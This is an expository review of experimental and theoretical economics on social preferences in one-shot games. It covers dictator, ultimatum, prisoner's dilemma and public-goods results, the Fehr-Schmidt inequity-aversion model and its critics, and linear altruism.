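# Social and moral preferences in normal-form games: inequity aversion, reciprocity and norms

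## Money games and how people play them

Social preferences are concerns for other people's payoffs or intentions as well as one's own payoff. Moral preferences are preferences for doing what one thinks is right. Economists and psychologists study both by having people play small games for real money, usually with strangers they will never meet. Since the early 1980s, researchers have repeatedly found that many players give money away, cooperate, or refuse an offer they consider unfair, even though another choice would have earned them more.

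Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) recount in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that economists first assumed that players maximise their own money, then wrote utility functions in which other players' money also counts, and more recently added a wish to do the right thing and a sensitivity to how an experimenter words the choices. Their review concerns normal-form games, in which all players choose once, at the same time, and the combination of choices determines what each receives. Such games exclude most of real life, where people haggle, meet again and remember past dealings, but they include simplified versions of cooperation and generosity.

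### Money, utility and equilibrium

A monetary payoff is the money a player receives. Utility is how much the player values the result. A utility function gives each result a number, so that an observer can describe the player's choices as seeking the highest number. When a player is unsure what the others will do, economists usually assume that she weights the utility of each possible result by its probability and maximises the sum, which is her expected utility.

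The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs in dollars (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the most utility, given what the others do. For a player who cares only about money, utility is the monetary payoff. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defecting is the best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by switching alone. If both players care only about money, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which pays each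 of them 1, although mutual cooperation would pay each of them 3.

Other payoffs in the same order give the same dilemma. The usual letters are T for the temptation payoff (5 here), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment payoff (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0), with T > R > P > S. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators earn more in total (6) than an exploiter and a victim (5).

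The table of money payoffs does not fully define a game, because the definition of a game includes the players' preferences. As Fehr and Charness (2023) note in *Social Preferences*, an experimenter knows the material payoffs but not how the participants value them. If πᵢ and πⱼ are the money that players i and j receive, player i may be maximising some function Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) instead of πᵢ alone. A model of preferences converts the experimenter's money payoffs into utilities, which define the game that people are really playing.

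Suppose, for instance, that both players feel bad about exploiting a cooperator, so bad that the 5 dollars are worth only 2 to them. Nothing else changes. The utilities are now:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection no longer dominates. The best response to cooperation is to cooperate (3 beats 2) and the best response to defection is still to defect (1 beats 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. A player's choice now depends on her beliefs. If she thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, she expects 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from defecting, so she cooperates when p is above one half. In the original money game, defecting has the higher expected payoff at every p. It is also hard to infer a motive from a single choice, since a defector may be greedy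 or may be a decent person who expects the other to defect.

Experimenters try to remove as many competing motives as they can. Outside the laboratory, someone who helps a neighbour may be generous, may expect a favour back, or may want a good reputation. Fehr and Charness give this as the reason for playing games one-shot (a single time with a given partner) and anonymously, so that neither future benefit nor reputation can motivate a kind act. They also concede that this setting may leave out important parts of social life. Some of the giving that remains may come from confusion about the rules, which is a question about measurement methods.

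### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who starts with nothing and has no say. A dictator who only wants to maximise their own money keeps all of it.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, summarised 25 years of these experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. Cochard and Flage (2023) restate these figures in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. Few dictators gave close to the average, and choices clustered at nothing and exactly half. Those who gave something gave about 44% on average (28.3% divided by 64%).

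Fehr and Charness put the typical average lower, at around 20%. Engel's pool covers many variants of the game, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's study in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception, its treatment of experiments that let dictators take money as well as give it.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A money-maximising responder accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible.

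Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers varied widely between groups. One group of 21 participants in Peru offered 26% and one group of 11 in Japan offered 51%, though much of that difference could be chance because the groups were so small. Nearly two thirds of the results come from samples made up mainly of economics or business students, so the averages do not represent people in general.

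The 16% is the rejection rate for the offers proposers actually made, most of which were fairly generous. Responders reject low offers much more often. According to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), responders tend to reject offers they see as unfair, which on average means less than 20 to 30% of the sum. A responder who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars to cost the proposer 8.

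Proposers' generosity is harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also make a decent offer. The gap between 28% in the dictator game and 40% here suggests that fear of rejection explains part of the generosity. It doesn't explain all of it, since proposers in studies cited by Capraro and colleagues typically offered more than the lowest amount they believed the responder would accept.

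The original ultimatum game is not in normal form, because the responder moves second, but the simultaneous version is. The proposer names an offer while the responder, without seeing it, names a minimum acceptable offer, and the division takes effect only if the offer is at least as large as the minimum. Raising the minimum can never earn a money-maximising responder more and may lose him an offer, so the lowest positive minimum is the safe choice. Even so, equal division is a Nash equilibrium between two entirely selfish players. If the proposer offers half and the responder's minimum is half, neither can gain money by changing alone, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, a higher one would give away money needlessly, and a lower minimum would leave the responder with the same half. Nearly every other division is also an equilibrium.

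People behave in broadly similar ways in the two versions. In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, offers were somewhat higher and responders were less willing to accept when responders had to give a cutoff in advance.

The median pie in that meta-analysis was 10 dollars, and people might be less fair when more money is at stake. Larney and colleagues tested this by combining 31 studies, with 3,233 participants, that varied the stakes. Higher stakes lowered the share offered in ultimatum games by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the share given in dictator games by 0.14, which is small. The drop in dictator giving was larger in studies with a bigger gap between low and high stakes.

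Very large sums may matter more. Larney and colleagues describe an experiment in Northeast India that raised the pie in the ultimatum game from 20 rupees to 20,000 (about 410 dollars). Proposers offered a significantly smaller share at the highest stake. Comparing across studies, Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest pie in their data to the largest, which was 17.6% of a country's annual income per head, reduces the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Responders also reject fewer offers when the pie is larger. That makes sense if they weigh money against fairness, since refusing a fifth of 410 dollars means giving up 82 dollars, compared with 2 dollars when the pie is 10. High stakes therefore reduce departures from selfishness without eliminating them, and Fehr and Charness report that many of these behaviours persist at stakes of up to 10,000 dollars.

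### Cooperating with strangers

*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes eight games, one of which closely resembles the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma. That game pays 800, 500, 200 and 20 points, which scales down to roughly 4.8, 3, 1.2 and 0.1. The experimenters labelled the two actions A and B to avoid steering participants with loaded words, and made them answer control questions about the payoffs before choosing.

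In this game, 38% of students at the University of Nottingham cooperated, as did 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups played all eight games and learned no results until the end. In a later experiment, 1,609 online workers each played only one game, and 53% of those given this game cooperated. Across the eight games, cooperation ranged from 28 to 49% among the students, from 40 to 60% among the first group of workers, and from 47 to 64% among those who played once. Roughly half of people cooperate, and slightly fewer students do, but the rate varies by game and by group.

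Cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which Gächter and colleagues measure as (R − P)/R. Money-maximisers would defect in all eight games whatever the exact payoffs, because defection is dominant in each. For the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the index is two thirds, near the higher of the two levels they tested.

The evidence is less clear on which other features of the payoffs matter. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, drew on 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that the risk of cooperating alone, (P − S)/P, best explains differences between one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues re-analysed only the 36 games in the data that satisfy both payoff conditions given earlier, the estimated effect of risk fell from −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer statistically significant. Thirty-six games is a small sample, but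 they also found no clear effect of risk in their own experiments.

The public-goods game extends the dilemma to groups and lets people cooperate by degrees. Each of n players receives an endowment e and puts some part of it, cᵢ, into a common pool. Player i then earns

e − cᵢ + m(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

where m, the marginal return, is what every player gets back for each unit in the pool. It lies between 1/n and 1. Because m is below 1, each unit a player contributes costs her more than it returns to her, and contributing nothing is dominant for a money-maximiser. Because m is above 1/n, each unit returns more to the group as a whole than it cost.

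With four players, endowments of 100 and m = 0.4, each player ends with 100 if no one contributes and 160 if everyone contributes their full endowment. If one player free-rides while the other three contribute fully, the free-rider ends with 220 and the others with 120 each.

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) used these numbers in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, with students in Austria and members of the British public who each made a single decision. Average contributions were between 40 and 50% of the endowment. Doubling the marginal return to 0.8 raised each player's payoff under full cooperation from 160 to 320, yet average contributions fell by 0.7 of a percentage point. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 8 points.

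This is hard to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma results, where people cooperate more when the gains from cooperation are greater. It is also a puzzle for any theory in which people contribute because of the good their money does. Struwe and colleagues conclude that one cannot simply apply findings from one game to the other. The marginal return has a well-established effect in repeated public-goods games, so perhaps people need some experience before they respond to it.

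### Outcomes and norms

These findings indicate that purely selfish people are a minority. Fehr and Charness also conclude, in the 2025 version of their review, that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort, though researchers disagree about which sort.

The simplest candidate explanations for how people play are outcome-based preferences, which depend only on how much money each player ends up with. Such preferences can include a dislike of inequality or a desire for a large total. They are easy to test because they imply that a player should be indifferent between two choices that offer the same sets of payoffs, whatever the actions are called and however the payoffs came about. According to Capraro and colleagues, outcome-based preferences explain giving, rejection and cooperation well, but are less successful at explaining behavior in experiments on lying and in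 dictator games where the dictator can take money as well as give it.

Other explanations appeal to norms. A personal norm is a person's own belief about the right thing to do in a situation. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of, and a descriptive norm is what people believe others do. The three can differ for the same person. For example, a dictator may think that she ought to give half, expect others to disapprove only if she gives nothing, and believe that most dictators keep everything.

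*Homo cooperans* (2026), by Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva and colleagues, links beliefs of this kind to behaviour among 101,123 people in 125 countries. Each person made one choice, paired with a stranger from their own country. According to the University of Bonn's announcement, *Most people cooperate* (2026), each player received 100 dollars for refusing to cooperate or 70 for cooperating, and if both cooperated, the researchers gave 400 dollars to the fight against climate change. Because this benefit went to a cause rather than to the players, the result is not directly comparable with that of a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Worldwide, 69% cooperated. People who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to do so themselves, and injunctive norms also played a part. On average, though, participants underestimated the descriptive norm, expecting only 47% of their compatriots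 to cooperate, 22 percentage points below the actual rate.

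## Inequity aversion: utility that falls when payoffs differ

Inequity aversion is a dislike of payoff differences, whether one has less than others or more. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt turned it into a utility function at the end of the 1990s, as did Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels. According to Fehr and Charness, both pairs wanted to explain why people look fair-minded in some experiments and selfish in others. Dictators pay to raise another person's payoff, while responders who reject an ultimatum offer pay to lower it. In experimental markets, people accept lopsided deals that they would refuse in an ultimatum game. Neither altruism nor spite alone can explain both the gifts and the rejections, but a player who dislikes inequality may give to someone who has less and hurt someone who has more.

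### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

For two players who earn πᵢ and πⱼ, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, write player i's utility as

Uᵢ = πᵢ − αᵢ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0).

Here max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The parameter α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. A player with α = 0.5 who earns 4 dollars while the other earns 10 has a utility of 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. A player with β = 0.25 who earns 10 while the other earns 4 has a utility of 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5. If both parameters are zero, the player cares only about their own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt assume that every population contains some people like this.

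With n players, the function becomes

Uᵢ = πᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0).

The player compares herself with each of the others and ignores inequality among them. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight on inequality from growing with the size of the group. Equal payoffs are a natural benchmark in a laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random, but a less obvious one elsewhere. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that workers in non-unionised firms compare their pay only with that of colleagues in the same firm.

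They restrict the parameters to β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. The first restriction means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. It is based on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which people ranked divisions of money between themselves and someone else. They strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and many also disliked earning more, though less strongly.

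Setting β at zero or above excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because including them would hardly change the equilibria of the games they study. The upper limit excludes people who, when ahead, would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar, as a player with β = 1 would.

There is no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up 1 dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With α = 4, the player will give up 1 dollar to make the other lose 1.25 dollars, which is spiteful but not absurd.

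### Offers, rejections and gifts

Suppose a proposer in an ultimatum game offers a share s of the money and keeps 1 − s. If s is below one half, the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting gives a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives 0. The responder accepts only if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

| α | Smallest acceptable share | Out of 10 dollars | Loss to the other that justifies giving up 1 dollar |
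|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 4.44 | 1.25 |

The threshold rises quickly with α at first and then approaches one half without reaching it. A responder with an α of one third rejects offers below 20%, and one with an α of 0.75 rejects offers below 30%. Real responders tend to start refusing somewhere in this range. No responder in the model rejects half or more, because she could remove an inequality in her own favour only by destroying the whole sum.

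A proposer with β above one half would offer half even if the responder could not reject the offer. A proposer with a lower β wants to keep as much as the responder will allow. If she knows the responder's threshold, she offers exactly that amount. Usually she does not know it, so she has to weigh a larger share for herself against a greater risk of rejection.

In the simultaneous version of the game, the responder names in advance the smallest share they will accept. A minimum of α/(1 + 2α) does at least as well as any other, whatever the proposer offers. Divisions that give the responder less than this are no longer equilibria. The model therefore narrows the range of equilibria but still leaves many, including equal division, which is also an equilibrium for selfish players.

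A dictator has no rejection to fear. If she gives away a share s of up to one half, her utility is

1 − s − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

This rises with s if β is above one half and falls if β is below it, because each dollar she gives costs her 1 dollar but narrows the gap by 2 dollars, which is worth 2β to her. She therefore gives either half or nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data contradict this all-or-nothing prediction. In one experiment they cite, 60% of dictators gave something but less than half. They suggest making each additional dollar of advantage hurt more than the last, so that a dictator stops giving when the next dollar is worth more to her than the relief from giving it away. They keep the linear version because it is simpler and because the change would not affect their main results for other games.

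### The prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game

In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation and mutual defection involve no inequality, so their utilities stay at 3 and 1. A player who exploits a cooperator is ahead by 5, and the victim is behind by 5. If both players have the same α and β, the utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
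| **Defect** | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is a best response to cooperation if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, that is, if β ≥ 0.4. For other payoffs the condition is β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S). Cooperating is never a best response to defection, since −5α is below 1 for every permitted α. If both players have a β of at least 0.4, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If only one player has a β that high, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because the other player always defects.

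The players also need confidence in each other. If a player expects cooperation with probability p, cooperating gives her 3p − 5α(1 − p) and defecting gives p(5 − 5β) + (1 − p). When β is above 0.4, she cooperates if

p ≥ (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, p must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. The earlier example of guilty players, in which exploiting a cooperator was worth only 2, also corresponds to β = 0.6, but a probability of one half was enough there because being exploited did not reduce utility any further. For all the parameter values that Fehr and Schmidt allow, p must exceed two thirds.

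This condition is hard to meet because only 40% of people in the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume have a β of 0.4 or more. Nobody with accurate beliefs could therefore expect an unknown partner to cooperate with a probability above 40%, so the model predicts that everyone will defect. Yet many people cooperated in the similar game run by Gächter and colleagues. The model can explain this only if people are too optimistic about one another or have some other motive.

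Fehr and Schmidt intended the model for players who have had several rounds to learn, and cooperation does decline with experience. Binmore and Shaked, two critics of the model, write in *Experimental Economics* that the defection rate in the one-shot dilemma is somewhat under 50% among inexperienced players and around 90% after about ten trials. The model fits the second figure much better than the first, but so does the assumption that players are purely selfish.

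Predictions differ more when one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. A second mover with β above 0.4 cooperates if the first mover did. If 40% of second movers are like this, a selfish first mover expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he cooperates. A first mover with α = 1 also loses utility when she earns less than the second mover. She expects 1.2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.8 from cooperating, so she defects. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously, but this difference alone doesn't show whether the first movers who cooperated were selfish.

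### Public goods and the power of one free rider

In the public-goods game, each unit contributed costs the contributor 1 − m and earns every other player m. It therefore reduces her lead over each of them by exactly 1. At best, if she is ahead of everyone, that relief is worth β to her. Contributing nothing is dominant if the cost exceeds the greatest possible relief:

1 − m > β, or m + β < 1.

With m = 0.4, everyone with a β below 0.6 contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

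People with a higher β may contribute, depending on the company. Suppose that k of the n players free-ride and that all the others contribute the same amount. A contributor who holds back one unit saves 1 − m. She also catches up by 1 with each free rider, which is worth αk/(n − 1) to her, and moves ahead by 1 of each fellow contributor, which costs her β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1). She keeps contributing only if that cost is at least as large as the two gains together, which simplifies to

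k/(n − 1) ≤ (m + β − 1)/(α + β).

A higher α makes this harder to satisfy, because people who strongly dislike earning less than others are the first to stop contributing. Since α is at least β and β is below 1, the right-hand side is always less than m/2. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if k/(n − 1) > m/2, nobody contributes in the only equilibrium. With four players and m = 0.4, a single free rider makes k/(n − 1) one third, which exceeds m/2 = 0.2. Even if the other three all prefer full cooperation, they contribute nothing once they know that the fourth won't contribute.

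Fehr and Schmidt compare this with the final periods of repeated public-goods experiments, in which 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. People behave very differently on a first attempt, and participants in the one-shot experiment by Struwe and colleagues made sizeable contributions. The model also doesn't explain why doubling m failed to raise contributions in that experiment, since doubling m lowers the β needed for contributing from 0.6 to 0.2. Fehr and Schmidt concede that an equilibrium model cannot explain how behaviour changes from the first period to the last.

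Contributions rise sharply when players can punish each other. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players learned what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. About 80% of players contributed their full endowment in the final period, whereas most of the same people contributed close to nothing when punishment was impossible. If all players were selfish, none would pay to punish, so the option to punish should not affect contributions.

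Inequity aversion makes the threat of punishment credible. If punishing costs less than it takes away, a cooperator who earns less than a free rider can narrow the gap by punishing him. A high α therefore protects cooperation here, although it destroys cooperation in the basic game. With four players, m = 0.4 and a cost of 0.2 per unit of punishment, one player with an α above 1.5 and a β of at least 0.6 can be enough to keep three selfish players contributing everything.

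Full cooperation is only one equilibrium of the game with punishment. In another, nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will naturally settle on full cooperation because it treats everyone equally and produces the most money. In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Shaked (2005) objected that zero contributions also treat everyone equally, and that Fehr and Schmidt gave no experimental evidence for their choice of equilibrium.

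### Why competing players accept unfair deals

Suppose a proposer offers a share s to several responders at once. If more than one accepts, one of them is chosen at random to receive it, and the other responders get nothing. If all reject, everyone gets nothing. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere ran this game with five responders. In the fifth and last period, 71% of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

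This looks like evidence against any concern for fairness. But consider a responder who knows that another responder will accept. If she ends up without the money, she has 0, the proposer has 1 − s and the lucky responder has s. She is behind by 1 in total, so with n players her utility is −α/(n − 1). If she gets the money, her utility is

s − α(1 − 2s)/(n − 1) − β(n − 2)s/(n − 1).

The second figure is larger than the first by

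s[1 + (2α − (n − 2)β)/(n − 1)],

which is positive for every α, because β is below 1. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a responder can turn an unequal division into an equal one by rejecting it. Here rejection only hands the money to a rival. The inequality is coming anyway, and the more she hates being behind, the more she gains by accepting.

Responders could still secure a share by rejecting low offers together, since each may prefer to reject if they expect all the others to do so. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, five responders who all had α = 4 and β = 0.6 could hold out for as much as 38% of the money. If just one of them has α = 0, the threat to reject fails and the offer falls to zero, provided that the proposer is willing to keep everything. With five responders, he is willing to do so unless his β exceeds 5/6.

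That last figure would be one half with a single responder. It rises with the number of responders because giving a dollar to one of them reduces the average gap by less. Shaked finds this implausible and asks whether people become less willing to help the victims of a disaster as the number of victims grows.

The same logic applies when proposers compete. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues had nine proposers make offers to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest. In each of four countries, the responder was getting practically everything within about six periods. In the model, a proposer who expects to lose prefers to outbid the winner, because that earns him money and puts him ahead of the other proposers instead of behind one of them. Bidding continues until the responder receives the whole sum, whatever the players' α and β.

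Shaked pointed out that the rules prevented the responder from choosing a fairer offer than the highest one, but with nine proposers only a responder with a β above 0.9 would want to choose one.

Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant when no single competitor can make the outcome more equal. They expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most goods markets, because a worker who has accepted a low wage can still respond by working less hard. Firms may therefore pay more than they have to, even when each job has many applicants.

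### Caring about one's share of the total

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, take a different comparison as their starting point. (The letters stand for equity, reciprocity and competition.) A player cares about her own money and about her share of everything the group earns, and not about how each of the others is doing. Her utility has the form

Uᵢ = vᵢ(πᵢ, rᵢ), where rᵢ = πᵢ/(π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ).

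If nobody earns anything, the share rᵢ counts as 1/n. For a given share, more money never lowers utility. For a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is 1/n, and it falls faster and faster as the share moves away from 1/n in either direction.

A simple two-player function with these properties is Uᵢ = aπᵢ − (b/2)(rᵢ − ½)², where a is the weight on money and b the weight on having an equal share. A dictator with this function who divides a sum of 1 keeps ½ + a/b, or everything if a/b is at least one half. She may give any amount below half but never exactly half, because very close to equality the discomfort of being ahead is too small to outweigh the gain from keeping slightly more. The linear Fehr-Schmidt model allows only gifts of half or nothing. Neither model fits all the choices of real dictators, who give nothing, half, or an amount in between.

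In the running prisoner's dilemma, the two models can give the same prediction. With this function, cooperating is a best response to cooperation if 3a ≥ 5a − b/8, or b ≥ 16a. Defecting is still the best response to defection. But in public-goods games, where players can reduce their contributions slightly, Fehr and Schmidt argue that the Bolton-Ockenfels model always predicts complete free-riding.

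The clearest disagreement requires three players, A, B and D. Suppose each starts with 6 dollars in a public-goods game with m = 2/3. A and B contribute everything and D contributes nothing, so A and B earn 8 dollars each and D earns 14. A can then pay 1 dollar to take 4 dollars away from either B or D.

| | A earns | B earns | D earns | A's share of the total | A's Fehr-Schmidt utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
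| **A punishes nobody** | 8 | 8 | 14 | 26.7% | 8 − 3α |
| **A punishes D** | 7 | 8 | 10 | 28% | 7 − 2α |
| **A punishes B** | 7 | 4 | 14 | 28% | 7 − 3.5α − 1.5β |

In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, A may be willing to pay for a share closer to one third, but she does not care whom she punishes, because taking money from B, her fellow contributor, raises her share just as much as taking it from D, the free rider. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, she punishes D if α is above 1 and never punishes B.

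Fehr and Gächter found that cooperators directed the great majority of punishments at free riders, which counts against the Bolton-Ockenfels model in this setting. The finding is weaker evidence that people punish because they dislike payoff gaps, since they may also punish free riders for behaving badly. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α and β may partly reflect reactions to other people's intentions, and that the group average may be the right comparison in some situations.

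### The dispute over the parameters

A model with two free parameters per person can fit a great deal, so Fehr and Schmidt tried to fix the parameters with one game and then apply them to others. They chose values of α to match rejections in ultimatum games and values of β to match offers. For one later calculation they also assumed that people with a high α have a high β. Together this gives four types of people:

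| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

Selfish proposers offer a third because 90% of responders accept that much, so they earn 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 on average. Only 60% of responders would accept a quarter, so that offer would earn 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45.

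Fehr and Schmidt then calculated how often this population should produce the results seen elsewhere. With five competing responders, there is an 83% chance that at least one has an α of zero, so most groups should end with an offer of zero. In a typical four-player public-goods game, only 2.6% of groups would have no player who free-rides whatever the others do. When players can punish each other, 61% of groups would contain enough people willing to do so. Fehr and Schmidt called this a crude first test.

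Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They charged that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model" to fit new data. Shaked had already criticized the original exercise in a 2005 pamphlet, which he emailed to more than 300 game theorists.

Shaked's best argument is that the β of 0.6 was chosen partly using results from the other games it was then supposed to predict. Offers of half in an ultimatum game show only that a proposer's β is at least one half. But β must be at least 0.6 for anyone to contribute in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where m was 0.4. At 0.59, the predicted 61% would become zero. It must also be below 5/6 for all proposers to exploit competing responders. At 0.84, the predicted 83% would drop to 50%.

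He also objected to pairing high α with high β, since an ultimatum game reveals a responder's α and a proposer's β but never both for the same person. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the two separate distributions Fehr and Schmidt had chosen allow only one pairing. β cannot exceed α, so the 30% with an α of zero must be the 30% with a β of zero. The 30% with an α of 0.5 cannot have a β of 0.6, so they must have a β of 0.25.

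A third complaint, from Shaked, was that a later survey presented what had been a crude test as "quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games. For public goods games without punishment, the parameters imply that about 97% of players contribute nothing, compared with the 73% observed.

Fehr and Schmidt replied to the critique in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), before it had appeared in print. They said their distribution was consistent with the ultimatum data and that they had never claimed it was the only one that was. They gave no reason for choosing 0.6.

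They responded to the charge of changing parameters by saying that three later papers on employment contracts all used the same simplified distribution, in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Solving those games with four types would have been very tedious, and the papers used the model to interpret results rather than to test it.

However, a distribution simplified for convenience in one set of games can give noticeably different answers in another. If 60% of responders accept anything and the rest insist on 40%, a selfish proposer earns 0.6 on average whether they offer next to nothing or 40%. Real proposers almost never offer next to nothing. In the punishment game, the simplification raises the chance that a group of four contains someone able to enforce cooperation from 61% to 87%.

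The contract results were mixed. In one experiment, employers could pay workers a voluntary bonus after seeing how hard they had worked. The model's prediction for average effort was close to the observed value (5.4 versus 5.2), but it underestimated the average bonus (6.2 versus 10.4). Many employers paid bonuses between the two amounts the model allows, or paid different bonuses for the same effort in different periods. Fehr and Schmidt respond that a model can identify an important force without predicting each person's choices.

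Eckel and Gintis (2009) defended Fehr and Schmidt in *Blaming the Messenger*. They argued that researchers should be sceptical when accepting a theory but not when proposing one, and that others had tested this theory extensively. Binmore and Shaked replied that neither this defence nor Fehr and Schmidt's own had refuted any of the factual claims in their critique.

The derivations hold. Shaked challenged the free-rider result in the borderline case k/(n − 1) = m/2, but he rightly dropped the objection, since β is strictly below 1. The account of competition also holds, and it is the model's most valuable result because it shows that markets can look selfish even when the people in them are fair-minded. This result hardly depends on the exact parameters, so the market games provide no positive evidence for inequity aversion. As Binmore and Shaked observed, the assumption that everyone maximises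 money predicts the outcomes of these games equally well.

The claim that ultimatum data alone predicted several games does not hold. Inequity aversion clearly predicts better than selfishness in only one of the four games, the punishment game, and that prediction depends on a value of β that the ultimatum data could not provide. A stricter test would measure each person's α and β in some games and predict the same person's choices in others. Fehr and Schmidt suggested this in 1999. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) ran such a test in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, in which the same participants played an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game.

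## Altruism, total payoff and fair shares

An inequity-averse player values another person's money when she has more than he does and resents it when she has less. An older and simpler assumption is that she gives it the same weight, w, in both cases:

Uᵢ = (1 − w)πᵢ + wπⱼ.

A player is altruistic if w is positive, selfish if w is zero, and spiteful if w is negative. At w = ½, she values a dollar equally, whoever receives it.

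This model, linear altruism, doesn't fit behaviour in the ultimatum game well. A responder gets a utility of (1 − w)s + w(1 − s) from accepting a share s, and 0 from rejecting it. An altruist therefore accepts every offer, and a responder who rejects a fifth of the money must have a w below −1/3. But proposers often offer more than the least they think the responder would accept. Each extra dollar such a proposer offers lowers her utility by 1 − w and raises it by w, so her w must be above one half. No single weight fits both kinds of behaviour, and a mixture of altruists and spiteful people doesn't fit well either, because a proposer with a w above one half should give away the whole sum, while generous proposers usually stop at about half.

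In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator costs a player 2 dollars and gives the other 3, which is worthwhile if w is at least 0.4. Cooperating with a defector costs only 1 dollar and gives the other 4, so a w of 0.2 is enough. A player with a w of 0.3 would therefore defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, whereas real people are more willing to cooperate when they expect cooperation.

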